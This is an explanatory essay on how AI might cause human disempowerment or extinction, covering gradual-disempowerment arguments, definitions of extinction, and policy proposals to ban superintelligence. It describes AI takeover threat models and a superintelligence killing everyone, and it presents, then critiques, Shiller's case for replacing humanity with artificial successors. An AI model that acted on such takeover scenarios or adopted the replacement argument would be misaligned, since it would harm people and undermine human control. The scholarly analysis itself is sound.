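Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. Another, which they think may matter even more, is that these systems can't run without people. That would no longer be true if AI did the work.

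About 60% of American economic output goes to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. Once AI can do the same jobs better and more cheaply, a company that keeps humans in charge loses customers and investors to one that doesn't. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, companies have less reason to make things for people.

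Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial example of what happens when that need is weaker, because their governments can be less responsive to citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police would depend on its citizens even less, and wouldn't have to worry that its soldiers might refuse an order to shoot protesters.

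Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideologies that ruined their believers have usually died out with them or lost out to those of neighbouring societies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would no longer apply if AIs could create ideas and pass them to other AIs, so anti-human ideas could last much longer and do more damage.

People might hope to use one system to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for everything on a state that no longer depended on them, so the income would last only as long as those in power wanted to pay it.

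Amodei accepts much of this. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and worries that democracy may stop working if that need goes away. His remedies include progressive taxes, and perhaps companies that go on paying employees long after their work stops having economic value. But he regards these as ways to gain time, because "in the end AI will be able to do everything".

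Competition gives Torres a better argument than human uselessness alone. If posthumans or their companies competed with one another, each might like humans and still outbid them for land, because any that held back would fall behind the rest. Even if sparing humanity took only a tiny share of their combined resources, perhaps none of them would give it up.

### Where extinction comes in

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, nobody has to die, and people may be richer than they are now because they own shares or receive a basic income, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are more vibrant than ever but marginal in the countries around them.

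In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop maintaining the infrastructure that keeps people alive. A made-up example shows how poverty and growth can go together. Let *Y* be the size of the economy, *s* the share that humans receive and *p* the price of necessities, each compared with today. The amount of necessities that humans can buy is then

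*sY* / *p*.

If the economy grows 100-fold and humans' share of it falls to 5%, humans would have five times as much money as they have today. But if AI's demand for land and energy makes necessities 20 times as expensive, they could buy only a quarter as much food as today, even though entertainment might be almost free.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that absolute disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. It doesn't estimate how likely this is. The paper considers permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe in itself, so its argument doesn't depend on anyone dying. It compares people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and sheltered by a system they can't understand.

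*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the economic part into a flowchart that ends with people out of work and unable to afford what they need to survive. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, goes further, giving a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and in that scenario he expects the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050.

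### Objections

Hunger is easy to notice, and people would try to stop it. A commenter on a forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that votes might no longer matter by then, or that AI might have shaped what voters believe. But one of these would have to happen before people went hungry, because otherwise they could vote for food. The objection is much weaker against relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer as they lose influence and may see nothing to complain about.

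*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than a small group seizing extreme power or a misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, and suggests that society could deal with the problems as they emerge. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned AI that made better decisions for us might increase our effective control over what happens. This is possible, but only if the AI keeps working for people in general rather than for the company or government that runs it.

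Loyal AIs might help each person defend their interests, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates for this. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives a reason to doubt this, using an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them, while other humans care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening to the forest, but that doesn't give them the power to stop it.

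The same post calls this a "Phase 2" problem, which people would still have to solve after aligning AI and preventing its worst misuse. It also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years, which would leave little time to respond to problems as they appear.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. This assumption matters most for extinction, because mass poverty could lead to revolts or industrial collapse, and either might halt AI's progress long before the last people died. Critch's version avoids this problem by assuming that automated industries could sustain an economy without any humans. Until machines can mine, build and repair everything they need, a famine that killed the workers would shut down the AI economy as well.

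## If humanity were changed or replaced, would that be extinction, and would it be as bad?

*Homo sapiens* could also disappear without a famine or a war. People might alter their children slightly in each generation until a biologist would call their descendants a different species, or they might have fewer and fewer children while machines took their place. Whether either counts as extinction depends partly on how the word is defined, a question biologists often face with other species. People who agree on the definition can still disagree about whether the outcome would be bad.

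### How biologists count extinctions

Biologists speak of pseudoextinction when no members of a species remain but their descendants live on as a different species. The usual example is the dinosaurs that evolved into birds. *Forty years later*, a review of the five largest mass extinctions, describes the fossil record as "likely replete with pseudo-extinction".

Whether such an event counts as an extinction depends on the method of counting. Researchers who work with fossils record an extinction when a recognisable form stops appearing in the rocks. Researchers who work with family trees of living species record one only when a branch ends. The two methods often give very different extinction rates. Silvestro, Warnock and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates*, trace much of the difference to pseudoextinction.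 They distinguish four events:

- In budding, a new species splits off and the old one survives.
- In bifurcation, the old species splits into two new ones and no longer exists.
- In anagenesis, the whole species changes into a single new one.
- In extinction without replacement, the species dies out and leaves no descendants.

The number of extinctions in the fossil record is then

*F* = *e* + *a* + *bs*,

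where *e* is the number of species that die out without replacement, *a* the number that change into a new species, *s* the number of splits and *b* the share of splits that are bifurcations. Suppose that, in some period, 5 species die out, 10 change into new ones and 10 split, half of them by bifurcation. Fossil researchers would count 5 + 10 + 5 = 20 extinctions, and researchers with a perfect family tree would count 5. Neither group has made a mistake. When Silvestro and colleagues compared fossils and family trees for nine groups of species, the extinction and speciation rates matched in only three. Once they allowed for pseudoextinction, eight of the nine were consistent.

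The main definitions of human extinction differ in the same way. Torres's terminal extinction resembles the fossil count because it includes any event after which no *Homo sapiens* remains. MacAskill's human extinction resembles the family-tree count because it requires the whole human lineage to end. If posthumans lived beside ordinary humans, that would be budding, and it would not be extinction under either definition.

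Even counting extinctions from fossils requires a line between the old species and the new one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, biologists use more than twenty definitions of "species". New species also usually form so slowly that any precise boundary would be arbitrary.

On a widely held view, an organism belongs to a species because of its ancestry, whatever its traits, so biologists can't settle the matter by finding a trait that makes someone human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a family. A son's best friend isn't a member of the family, even if the two look exactly alike. Similarly, a person born without the ability to reason is still human, and a machine with every human ability is not. This view identifies who belongs to our species, but it doesn't settle whether what we value about humanity has survived.

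### Ten generations of change

Suppose parents begin to alter their children's genes, at first to prevent disease and later to give them abilities that no human has had. The changes are small in each generation and every family makes them freely. Nobody dies early, and people have as many children as they want. Ten generations of these changes would take 300 years, at 30 years per generation.

Suppose also that two people can have children together if no more than four generations of change separate them. People from generation 4 could have had children with people from the original population or from generation 8, but people from the original population could not have had children with people from generation 8. If being able to interbreed makes two populations the same species, generation 4 is the same species as both the original population and generation 8, even though those two are different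 species from each other.

Biologists could agree to start the new species at generation 5, the first that couldn't have interbred with the original population. But people in generation 5 could have had children with people in generation 1, whom everyone regards as human. A different rule would give a different date, but under any rule nothing would happen to anyone on the day *Homo sapiens* officially ended.

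By generation 10, terminal extinction has occurred if the descendants are no longer *Homo sapiens* and no unaltered people remain. It is not final extinction, because the descendants are our successors. If some families had refused the changes in every generation, there would be two species and neither kind of extinction.

The absence of victims doesn't mean that the change must be good. Suppose that each generation keeps 90% of whatever we value about the one before. Parents would find their children a little strange but recognisable. After ten generations, the share left would be

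0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35,

so about two-thirds would be gone, although no generation lost more than a tenth. If each generation instead improved on its parents by 10%, the tenth would have about 2.6 times as much of what we value. Biologists would see the same pseudoextinction in both cases.

### Descent, continuity and consent

Slow genetic change, mind uploading and newly built AIs could each leave the world without *Homo sapiens*. They differ in whether the successors descend from us, whether any existing person lives on, and whether the people affected agree to the change.

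| | Do they descend from us? | Do existing people live on? | Who can consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic change over ten generations | Yes, by ordinary birth | No, but nobody dies early | Parents can; children can't, as with any birth |
| Uploading | Each upload comes from one person's brain | Disputed | Each person, if they understand what uploading does |
| Newly built AIs | Only in the sense that humans made them | No | The builders can; everyone else may have no say |

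Descent is clearest in the genetic case, but it may not be enough for humanity to continue. Finneron-Burns discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. Everyone has human parents and the species survives, but Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Conversely, AIs that had learned from human books might preserve much of our culture without having any human ancestors.

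Whether uploaded people live on depends on what a person is. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* describes the two answers philosophers mainly defend. Animalists think each of us is a human organism. If they are right, an upload is a new being, not the person whose brain was scanned. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, which survives as long as there is enough continuity in features such as memory, character and intentions. Its supporters often point to brain transplants, since many of us feel we would go wherever our brain went. On this approach, an upload might be the same person, unless the right kind of mind needs a living brain.

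Sauchelli tests these views by imagining a population whose environment is collapsing. To survive, people gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts until only the upper brain is biological. The procedure works, and everyone wakes up with their memories. An animalist would have to call this our extinction, even if their view also covered species that evolved from ours. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not call it extinction. If so, they should adopt the psychological approach. But that approach has an unwelcome implication too. If people are made of connected memories, an event that erased all memories could end everyone's existence while leaving eight billion healthy bodies.

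On the psychological approach, even a newly built AI might count as "one of us", if consciousness and the other mental states that matter can exist in a machine. Sauchelli concludes that a future in which only such AIs survived would not necessarily be our extinction. But even if the AIs were the same kind of being as us, the people who had died would not live on in them, just as a woman does not live on in her great-grandchild although both are human.

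Consent affects whether anyone has been wronged, though not whether a species has gone extinct. It is hardest to obtain for uploading. If animalism is true, people who volunteer expecting to wake up in a computer are unknowingly agreeing to die. If humanity's successors are newly built AIs, a few companies could create them without asking everyone else.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres illustrates the difference between going extinct and being extinct with two people who both think it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity. One objects only to the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short. The other also objects to what would be missing afterwards, above all the people who would never be born. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, or about 60,000 for every person alive today.

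To bring out this disagreement, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the 1% who survived the first (about 83 million people today) could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

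Parfit's example assumes that nobody follows us. Successors may supply some of what would otherwise be missing, such as happy lives or scientific discoveries, but they can't undo the harm of going extinct. So a good successor could make our extinction less bad only by reducing the part of the badness that comes from being extinct.

### Three views of an AI that kills everyone

Torres compares three positions on extinction by asking what each implies about a superintelligence that kills everyone on Earth in a week. Nearly everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but the positions differ on whether anything else about the outcome would be good or bad.

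Equivalence theorists count only the harm done in the process of going extinct, so for them an AI massacre would be the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could kill more people. But suppose the AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the last person died of old age 120 years later. If nobody suffered as a result, these theorists would say that nothing bad had happened. They disagree about an instant and painless massacre. Those who agree with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies may find nothing bad in it, while most people would say that the victims lost the rest of their lives.

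An equivalence theorist can still think that extinction would be worse to experience than other disasters, because people who knew it was happening would have no hope that their children or anything they had worked for would survive. Mary Shelley described this kind of despair in *The Last Man*, an 1826 novel whose narrator outlives the rest of humanity.

Further-loss theorists think that being extinct is bad as well. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible regret the happy lives that nobody will live. Others regret unfinished science, art that nobody will look at, or the end of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. These theorists would object even if everyone freely chose not to have children. Henry Sidgwick, a 19th-century utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Many of them would say that losing the future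 was far worse than the eight billion deaths in the AI massacre.

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, because life contains too much suffering or because humans destroy other forms of life. Most of them, including Benatar, reject killing, so they would be horrified by the massacre but still think the world was better afterward. They would be pleased if the AI instead persuaded people to stop having children.

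The table applies these positions to four events. The entries for successors are what the positions seem to imply, because Torres mainly considers an AI with no moral value of its own.

| Event | Equivalence | Further-loss | Pro-extinctionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and nothing conscious remains | As bad as the deaths and suffering | Worse than the deaths and suffering alone | Terrible deaths, followed by a better world |
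| An AI kills everyone and conscious successors flourish | As bad as the deaths and suffering | The deaths and suffering, plus whatever the successors can't replace | Terrible deaths; the rest depends on how much the successors suffer or destroy |
| Everyone freely chooses to have no children | Not bad | Very bad | Good |
| Humanity changes over ten generations | Not bad | Depends on what the descendants keep | Depends on whether they suffer less and do less damage |

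Torres mostly favours the equivalence view but has some sympathy for the other two, including a further-loss view that Torres calls "humanism". That sympathy helps explain how Torres can also want people to value our species as an end in itself.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Some public advocates of AI succession appeal to cosmic evolution. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), starts from something much more ordinary, the belief that we shouldn't ruin the lives of future generations for a small benefit to ourselves. His argument runs as follows:

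1. We will be able to build artificial minds with whatever morally important traits we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can never be satisfied.
3. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make life much better for those who come after us, we should make it, even if different beings come to exist as a result.
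4. The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial beings with better lives.
5. So once we can build such beings, we should let the human race end and leave the resources to them.

The third step is the most important. Shiller defends it with a puzzle about climate change. If we cut emissions, people will lead different lives, meet different partners and have different children. The people who suffer in a hotter world would never have been born if we had acted otherwise, so they can't complain that we made them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to leave them such a world. Shiller infers that we have a duty to make life go well for whoever comes next, and he sees no good reason why we should have to avoid making the future worse but never have to make it better.

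He adds that nearly every policy has both good and bad effects in the long run, so if only the bad ones counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows convincingly that benefits to future beings count for something. It doesn't show that they count as much as harms do, or that they outweigh having descendants, which people care about deeply.

Shiller argues that replacing ourselves with artificial beings would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but he leaves open whether we have an obligation to do it. He rules out force and suicide, so his argument doesn't support an AI that kills people to make room for itself. Humanity could end because one generation had artificial children instead of biological ones, or because each generation was much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children.

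Shiller's argument also gives little support to building a superintelligence quickly. He assumes that designers can choose what their creations are like, but people who warn about misaligned AI fear that nobody can do this yet. An AI whose aims surprised its makers would not meet his conditions.

One objection Shiller considers is that struggle and failure give human lives their depth. He replies that designers could include whatever struggles make a life better, even a tendency to fall in love with the wrong person. He also thinks it very unlikely that evolution gave us exactly the right amount of misery.

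Shiller thinks it would be easier to create artificial beings than to improve humans, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Even perfected humans would need food and living space, and artificial beings might need far less.

He has more trouble with the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and gorillas do. He argues that artificial beings could be far more varied than we are, but then concedes that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities, in which case our species wouldn't be extinct.

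This concession seems to weaken his argument very little. If each generation were half the size of the last, today's 8.3 billion people would have about 8.1 million descendants after ten generations. If each person used as much as people do now, 99.9% of what humanity uses would already be free for artificial beings, and letting the remaining humans die out would add at most 0.1%. So the argument from resources supports a much smaller human population, but hardly supports extinction. Shiller could answer that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity. But those people might be glad to be alive, and their parents might want them for reasons unrelated to diversity.

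### Attachment to humanity

Another reply to Shiller is that humanity itself matters to us, however good its replacement might be. Finneron-Burns thinks that anyone who says this must explain why human bodies are important if machines could do everything humans do. Her answer, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that it can matter to us which species writes the symphonies because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

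Shiller compares this attachment to favouritism towards one's own sex or race. Sauchelli is also unconvinced, because he thinks we would need a strong reason why kinship should matter before we let it guide our choices.

The comparison with racism is weaker than it looks. Racism is wrong largely because it leads people to mistreat others who already exist. The artificial beings in Shiller's argument don't exist yet, so people who go on having children are not mistreating them. The comparison would be much fairer once such beings existed, because denying a conscious machine protection from pain just because it is made of silicon would be very much like prejudice.

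Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, offers a further reason to keep humanity going, which is that humanity has "final value". He means that it is valuable for its own sake and that trying to sustain it is the right response. He contrasts this with the explanation that we have reason to make the number of happy lives as large as possible. If humanity has final value, a larger number of happy machines is not a substitute for it.

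Whether replacement would be as bad depends on what exactly has this value. Finneron-Burns points out that we can treasure the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, whereas humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep replacing the old. We can extend the comparison to replacement. If a forester replaced every oak with a faster-growing tree, there would still be a forest, but someone who loved the oak wood would have lost it. The special features that Frick lists include language, rational thought, moral sensitivity and art. If those abilities are what we should sustain, machines might be able to carry them on. To reject replacement, Frick would have to say that the value also lies in the particular species or its history.

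Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against giving humanity any such value beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, Shiller's argument becomes harder to reject, because the artificial beings Shiller describes would have more welfare than we do. People who want to prevent extinction only for the sake of future happiness therefore have the hardest time explaining why the happy beings should be human.

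### What replacement would cost people who are alive

Shiller's principle applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, so an opponent can accept the principle and argue that we would sacrifice a lot. Many people want grandchildren, or hope that their language, religion or football club will outlast them. A decision to end humanity would defeat those hopes even if nobody died early.

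Shiller replies that the last humans needn't be lonely or in despair, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. Danaher goes further in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that creating such beings could make our lives more meaningful. One reason is that they could provide what the philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after we have died. A teacher whose best pupils were machines might well feel that her work lived on in them. But this would comfort only people who see the machines as heirs, and someone who saw them as appliances would feel that their family line had ended.

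If only people who were glad to give up having human children did so, the harm could be small, but humanity probably wouldn't end. Suppose that 99% of people chose artificial offspring and the other 1%, about 83 million people, kept having three children per couple. If their descendants did the same, the group would grow by half each generation and exceed eight billion after 12 generations, or 360 years. Real families don't keep up their habits that consistently, but a voluntary extinction would still need almost everyone to agree for centuries. Preventing the rest from having children would be the kind of force that Shiller rejects.

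### Would the successors be conscious?

Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could make conscious machines, or whether we could ever know that we had. But he points out that this doubt doesn't settle the moral question, because someone who opposes replacement only because machines may feel nothing would have to support it if scientists showed that machines do feel. Sauchelli is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow a digital system to have the kind of consciousness that he thinks makes us who we are.

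Perhaps successors that felt nothing could still be worth having. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) discusses the case that Vilaça later defended against Torres, in which a doomed humanity leaves silicon successors behind. The paper argues that even if these beings were not sentient, they could bear witness to what humans had done and might find a way to create consciousness again. Lavazza and Vilaça also mention an experiment in which ChatGPT-4's results in behavioural games and a personality test closely resembled those of randomly chosen people from many countries. They take this as a reason to doubt that our successors would be an entirely different kind of being.

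The experiment is weak evidence about consciousness, because a system trained on a huge amount of human writing would probably give human-like answers whether or not it felt anything. The argument about witnesses is better, but it applies only to the situation Lavazza and Vilaça describe, where humanity is doomed anyway and unconscious machines that might one day restore consciousness are better than nothing. It doesn't apply to Shiller's case, where the alternative to the machines is a living humanity.

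Some simple arithmetic shows how doubt about consciousness affects his argument. Let *c* be the probability that the successors would be conscious, and suppose that a future full of conscious successors would be *v* times as good as a future full of humans. If a future without consciousness is worth nothing, replacement has the higher expected value when

*c* × *v* > 1.

The chance *c* would have to be above 10% if the successors' future would be ten times as good as ours, but only above one in a million if it would be a million times as good.

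Few people would end the human race on odds like that, and they can refuse without rejecting expected value, because the calculation leaves out the option of waiting. People could build a few artificial minds and study them for a century while still having children. Humanity could still step aside later if the minds turned out to be conscious and happy. If they weren't conscious, people would have lost only some time, whereas extinction would have removed the chance to correct the mistake.

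A conscious successor could also care about nothing we care about. It might be extremely happy but have no friends, curiosity or sense of right and wrong. A person who thinks only happiness matters would be satisfied with it. Anyone who also values friendship or knowledge would say that something important had been lost, and learning more about the machine's experiences would not change their mind.

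### Disagreements that facts and definitions can't settle

People could disagree about whether the ten generations of change were bad even if they agreed on everything else about them. They could all know that nobody was coerced and that the descendants are conscious and much happier than we are. They could also agree to say that *Homo sapiens* is terminally extinct and has left successors.

An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this change, because nobody suffered or died early. Bostrom has written that such a change might be very desirable. Shiller would presumably welcome the happier lives. Finneron-Burns would ask whether the descendants still have human bodies. If they don't, she would say humanity has ended, and she thinks intelligent life carrying on without humans is no better than humans dying out.

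Changing the example helps to separate these views. Suppose everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the last person dies peacefully. A year later, friendly aliens who have never heard of us settle the empty planet. They are exactly as happy, clever and artistic as our descendants would have been.

A person who thinks this is just as good as having the descendants cares how well lives go, not whose lives they are. Someone who thinks it is worse values descent, or the inheritance of human culture, for its own sake. A third person may find both endings equally sad because neither includes human beings, and a fourth may regret neither because nobody was harmed.

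They would also disagree about whether the fact that a being would be happy gives us any reason to create it. Some philosophers think that adding happy lives makes the world neither better nor worse, so they can reject Shiller's argument even if he is right about consciousness and all of humanity's failings. Some of them still want humanity to continue, but they need another reason, such as Frick's idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

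## What difference does the meaning make to what should be done?

People who disagree about whether a peaceful end of *Homo sapiens* would be bad can still support the same law now. Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares all think governments should stop companies from building a superintelligence. They disagree about whether governments should ever let anyone resume, partly because they want to prevent different kinds of extinction.

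### Delay or a permanent ban

In a 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down", which meant convincing the major powers to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. In a footnote to this objective, MIRI called never building smarter-than-human systems "tragic", so the shutdown would end once people knew how to build them safely.

Someone who fears that a misaligned AI will kill everyone can consistently support a temporary halt to AI development. If people learn to build an AI that won't kill everyone, the reason for the halt is gone. On Bostrom's definition, a halt that never ended might itself be an existential catastrophe.

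In Truthdig, Torres gives two reasons for a permanent ban on superintelligence. One is that even an obedient superintelligence is a threat if the danger is the end of *Homo sapiens* by any route. The other is that nobody could keep a superintelligence under control, which would be a reason for a ban whatever "extinction" means.

Stop AI, a group that uses non-violent civil disobedience, relies mainly on the argument about control. It says nobody should ever build a smarter-than-human AI, because no experiment could prove that it will never want something that leads to our extinction. Even airliners don't meet this very high standard, since no experiment can prove that one will never crash. But it is reasonable to demand more of a superintelligence, because an airliner can't kill everyone.

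A demand for a permanent ban doesn't show what the speaker means by extinction, because a person who worried only about being killed could accept Stop AI's argument. Asking what the speaker would do if someone solved alignment tomorrow would reveal more. Yudkowsky and Soares would want humanity to go ahead eventually. Torres would still object, and Stop AI might too, because it also believes that human thought should "always remain at the forefront of intelligence".

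Torres's worry about posthumans also applies if people become posthuman slowly, through gene editing and brain implants. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't prevent that. Someone determined to preserve *Homo sapiens* would have to restrict those technologies too, or make sure that people who refused them were safe.

Delaying AI might even speed up the creation of posthumans. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would prefer that people first enhance their minds, for example by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter "(trans)humans" who result. This may not bother someone who supports a halt only to avoid being killed, but someone who wants a future without posthumans would be helping to provide time that two of the halt's best-known advocates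 hope to use to create them.

### How much would each forbid?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by a team at MIRI, proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using today's AI.

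Stop AI would begin by destroying every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what GPT-4 needed. It would then phase out every neural network trained with more than 10<sup>12</sup> operations, which includes almost every one in use today. A laptop can do that many operations in seconds, and the limit is ten billion times lower than the level at which the MIRI team would start monitoring.

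Part of the difference comes from Stop AI's other aims, which include ending deepfakes and protecting jobs. But the group also chose such a low limit because better algorithms will let developers do more with less computing. PauseAI (2024), a campaign for a halt with conditions, warns that training a superintelligence may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of new algorithms and even improvements in computer hardware. Tracking expensive chips might be enough to enforce a halt of a few decades, but a permanent ban would have to keep working after such chips became cheap.

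### What would end the halt?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Max Tegmark, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* points out that the proposed ban is narrower than a pause on AI, because companies could keep building ordinary systems.

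Some 2026 proposals are more limited. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, though it doesn't ask anyone to use them yet. It warns that AI may advance faster than our ability to control it, but doesn't mention extinction.

In September, Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to propose a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Their summary of the bill gives no condition for lifting the ban on superintelligence.

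| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Not applicable |
| Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| MIRI | The most advanced AI | When humanity knows how to build smarter-than-human AI safely |
| PauseAI | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | When its safety can be guaranteed and it is under democratic control; never, if alignment is unsolvable |
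| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI | Superintelligence never; advanced AI once the agency has set its rules |
| Stop AI | General-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above | Never |

None of the conditions for resuming requires *Homo sapiens* to survive. Suppose a company builds an obedient superintelligence, scientists agree that it is safe, and its first project is to upload everyone who volunteers. The project could satisfy the Future of Life Institute's scientific condition even if everyone eventually volunteered. People who want our species to continue would have to rely on the public support requirement, which protects them only if the public knows what it is agreeing to.

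The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closer to Torres's concern. Its preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that "even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". But it sets the same two conditions for superintelligence as the 2025 statement. Its other principles, which keep humanity in control and deny AI legal personhood, would rule out handing the world to AIs. They wouldn't clearly stop people from altering themselves, because altered people might count as the "humanity" in control.

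Even the permanent ban isn't evidence that its sponsors share Torres's view. Sanders says he wants it because AI companies are losing control of their technology. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", so officials wouldn't have to show that a system could kill anyone. The definition also covers AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which might include systems already on sale.

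### If only total extinction counts

The definition changes priorities most if only MacAskill's total extinction counts as extinction. Most work on preventing an AI takeover then counts as improving the future of whatever intelligence survives, rather than preventing extinction.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and keeps running, and a 1% chance that a pandemic kills everyone and no intelligent life evolves afterwards. A charity trying to prevent the extinction of *Homo sapiens* would have good reason to spend more on preventing the AI catastrophe. If it wanted to prevent only total extinction, it would spend its money on preventing the pandemic. It might even pay engineers to make AI independent of human workers so that some intelligence would outlast us, although this would also make it easier for an AI to kill us and keep running.

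MacAskill suggests comparing four aims rather than concluding that AI safety matters less. The aims are to make sure that intelligent life has any future, to make it more likely that humans control that future, to improve the futures humans control, and to improve the futures AI controls. Preventing an AI takeover mainly serves the second aim. The fourth might appeal to someone who thinks a takeover is likely and that AIs could have valuable lives, but it offers little to someone whose main concern is that people survive.

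### The case for one broad phrase

In practice, many measures would prevent both death and disempowerment. An AI that meant to kill everyone would usually have to overpower people first, so a treaty that stopped companies from building such an AI would protect people from both outcomes. *An International Agreement* adds that even people who aren't worried about misalignment may support a halt, because it would also reduce mass unemployment and the misuse of AI.

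Greenblatt thinks moderate differences in how many people a takeover would kill change little about what we should do. Some arithmetic shows when he is right. Let *E* be how bad it would be for everyone to die, *L* how bad it would be to live on under AI control forever, and *k* the chance that a takeover kills everyone. If we ignore takeovers that kill only some people, the expected badness of a takeover is

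*kE* + (1 − *k*)*L*.

If losing control is as bad as extinction, *k* makes no difference. If it is only a tenth as bad, a takeover that is certain to kill everyone is about three times as bad as one with a 25% chance of doing so, because

0.25*E* + 0.75 × 0.1*E* = 0.325*E*.

Even then, a 10% risk of the less deadly takeover would be as bad as a 3.25% risk of everyone dying. *An International Agreement* notes that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than 10%, with far fewer deaths at stake. So the case for strong precautions still holds, though it would be much weaker for someone who thought a takeover would almost never kill everyone and didn't much mind living under AI control.

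The broad phrase is less useful for choosing between measures that prevent a takeover and measures that make one less deadly. Training AIs to care slightly about human survival might save billions of lives without keeping humans in charge. It could also make a company more willing to risk a takeover, if it believed its AI would spare people.

### The case for saying which extinction

People can't give informed consent to a policy if they don't know what it is supposed to lead to. In a US poll released with the 2025 statement, 64% of people thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. A poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found 69% in favour of a similar prohibition and 9% against.

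Both questions contain the word "until". A person who never wants anyone to build superintelligence would probably still agree, since disagreeing would seem to mean that companies could build it now. The polls show that many people want a halt, but we can't tell from them how many want the halt to end.

The same uncertainty affects people who campaign for these laws. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill by Sanders and Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The bill's ban is permanent, but Scholz can sincerely support it because it could be repealed in a later decade if he no longer needs it.

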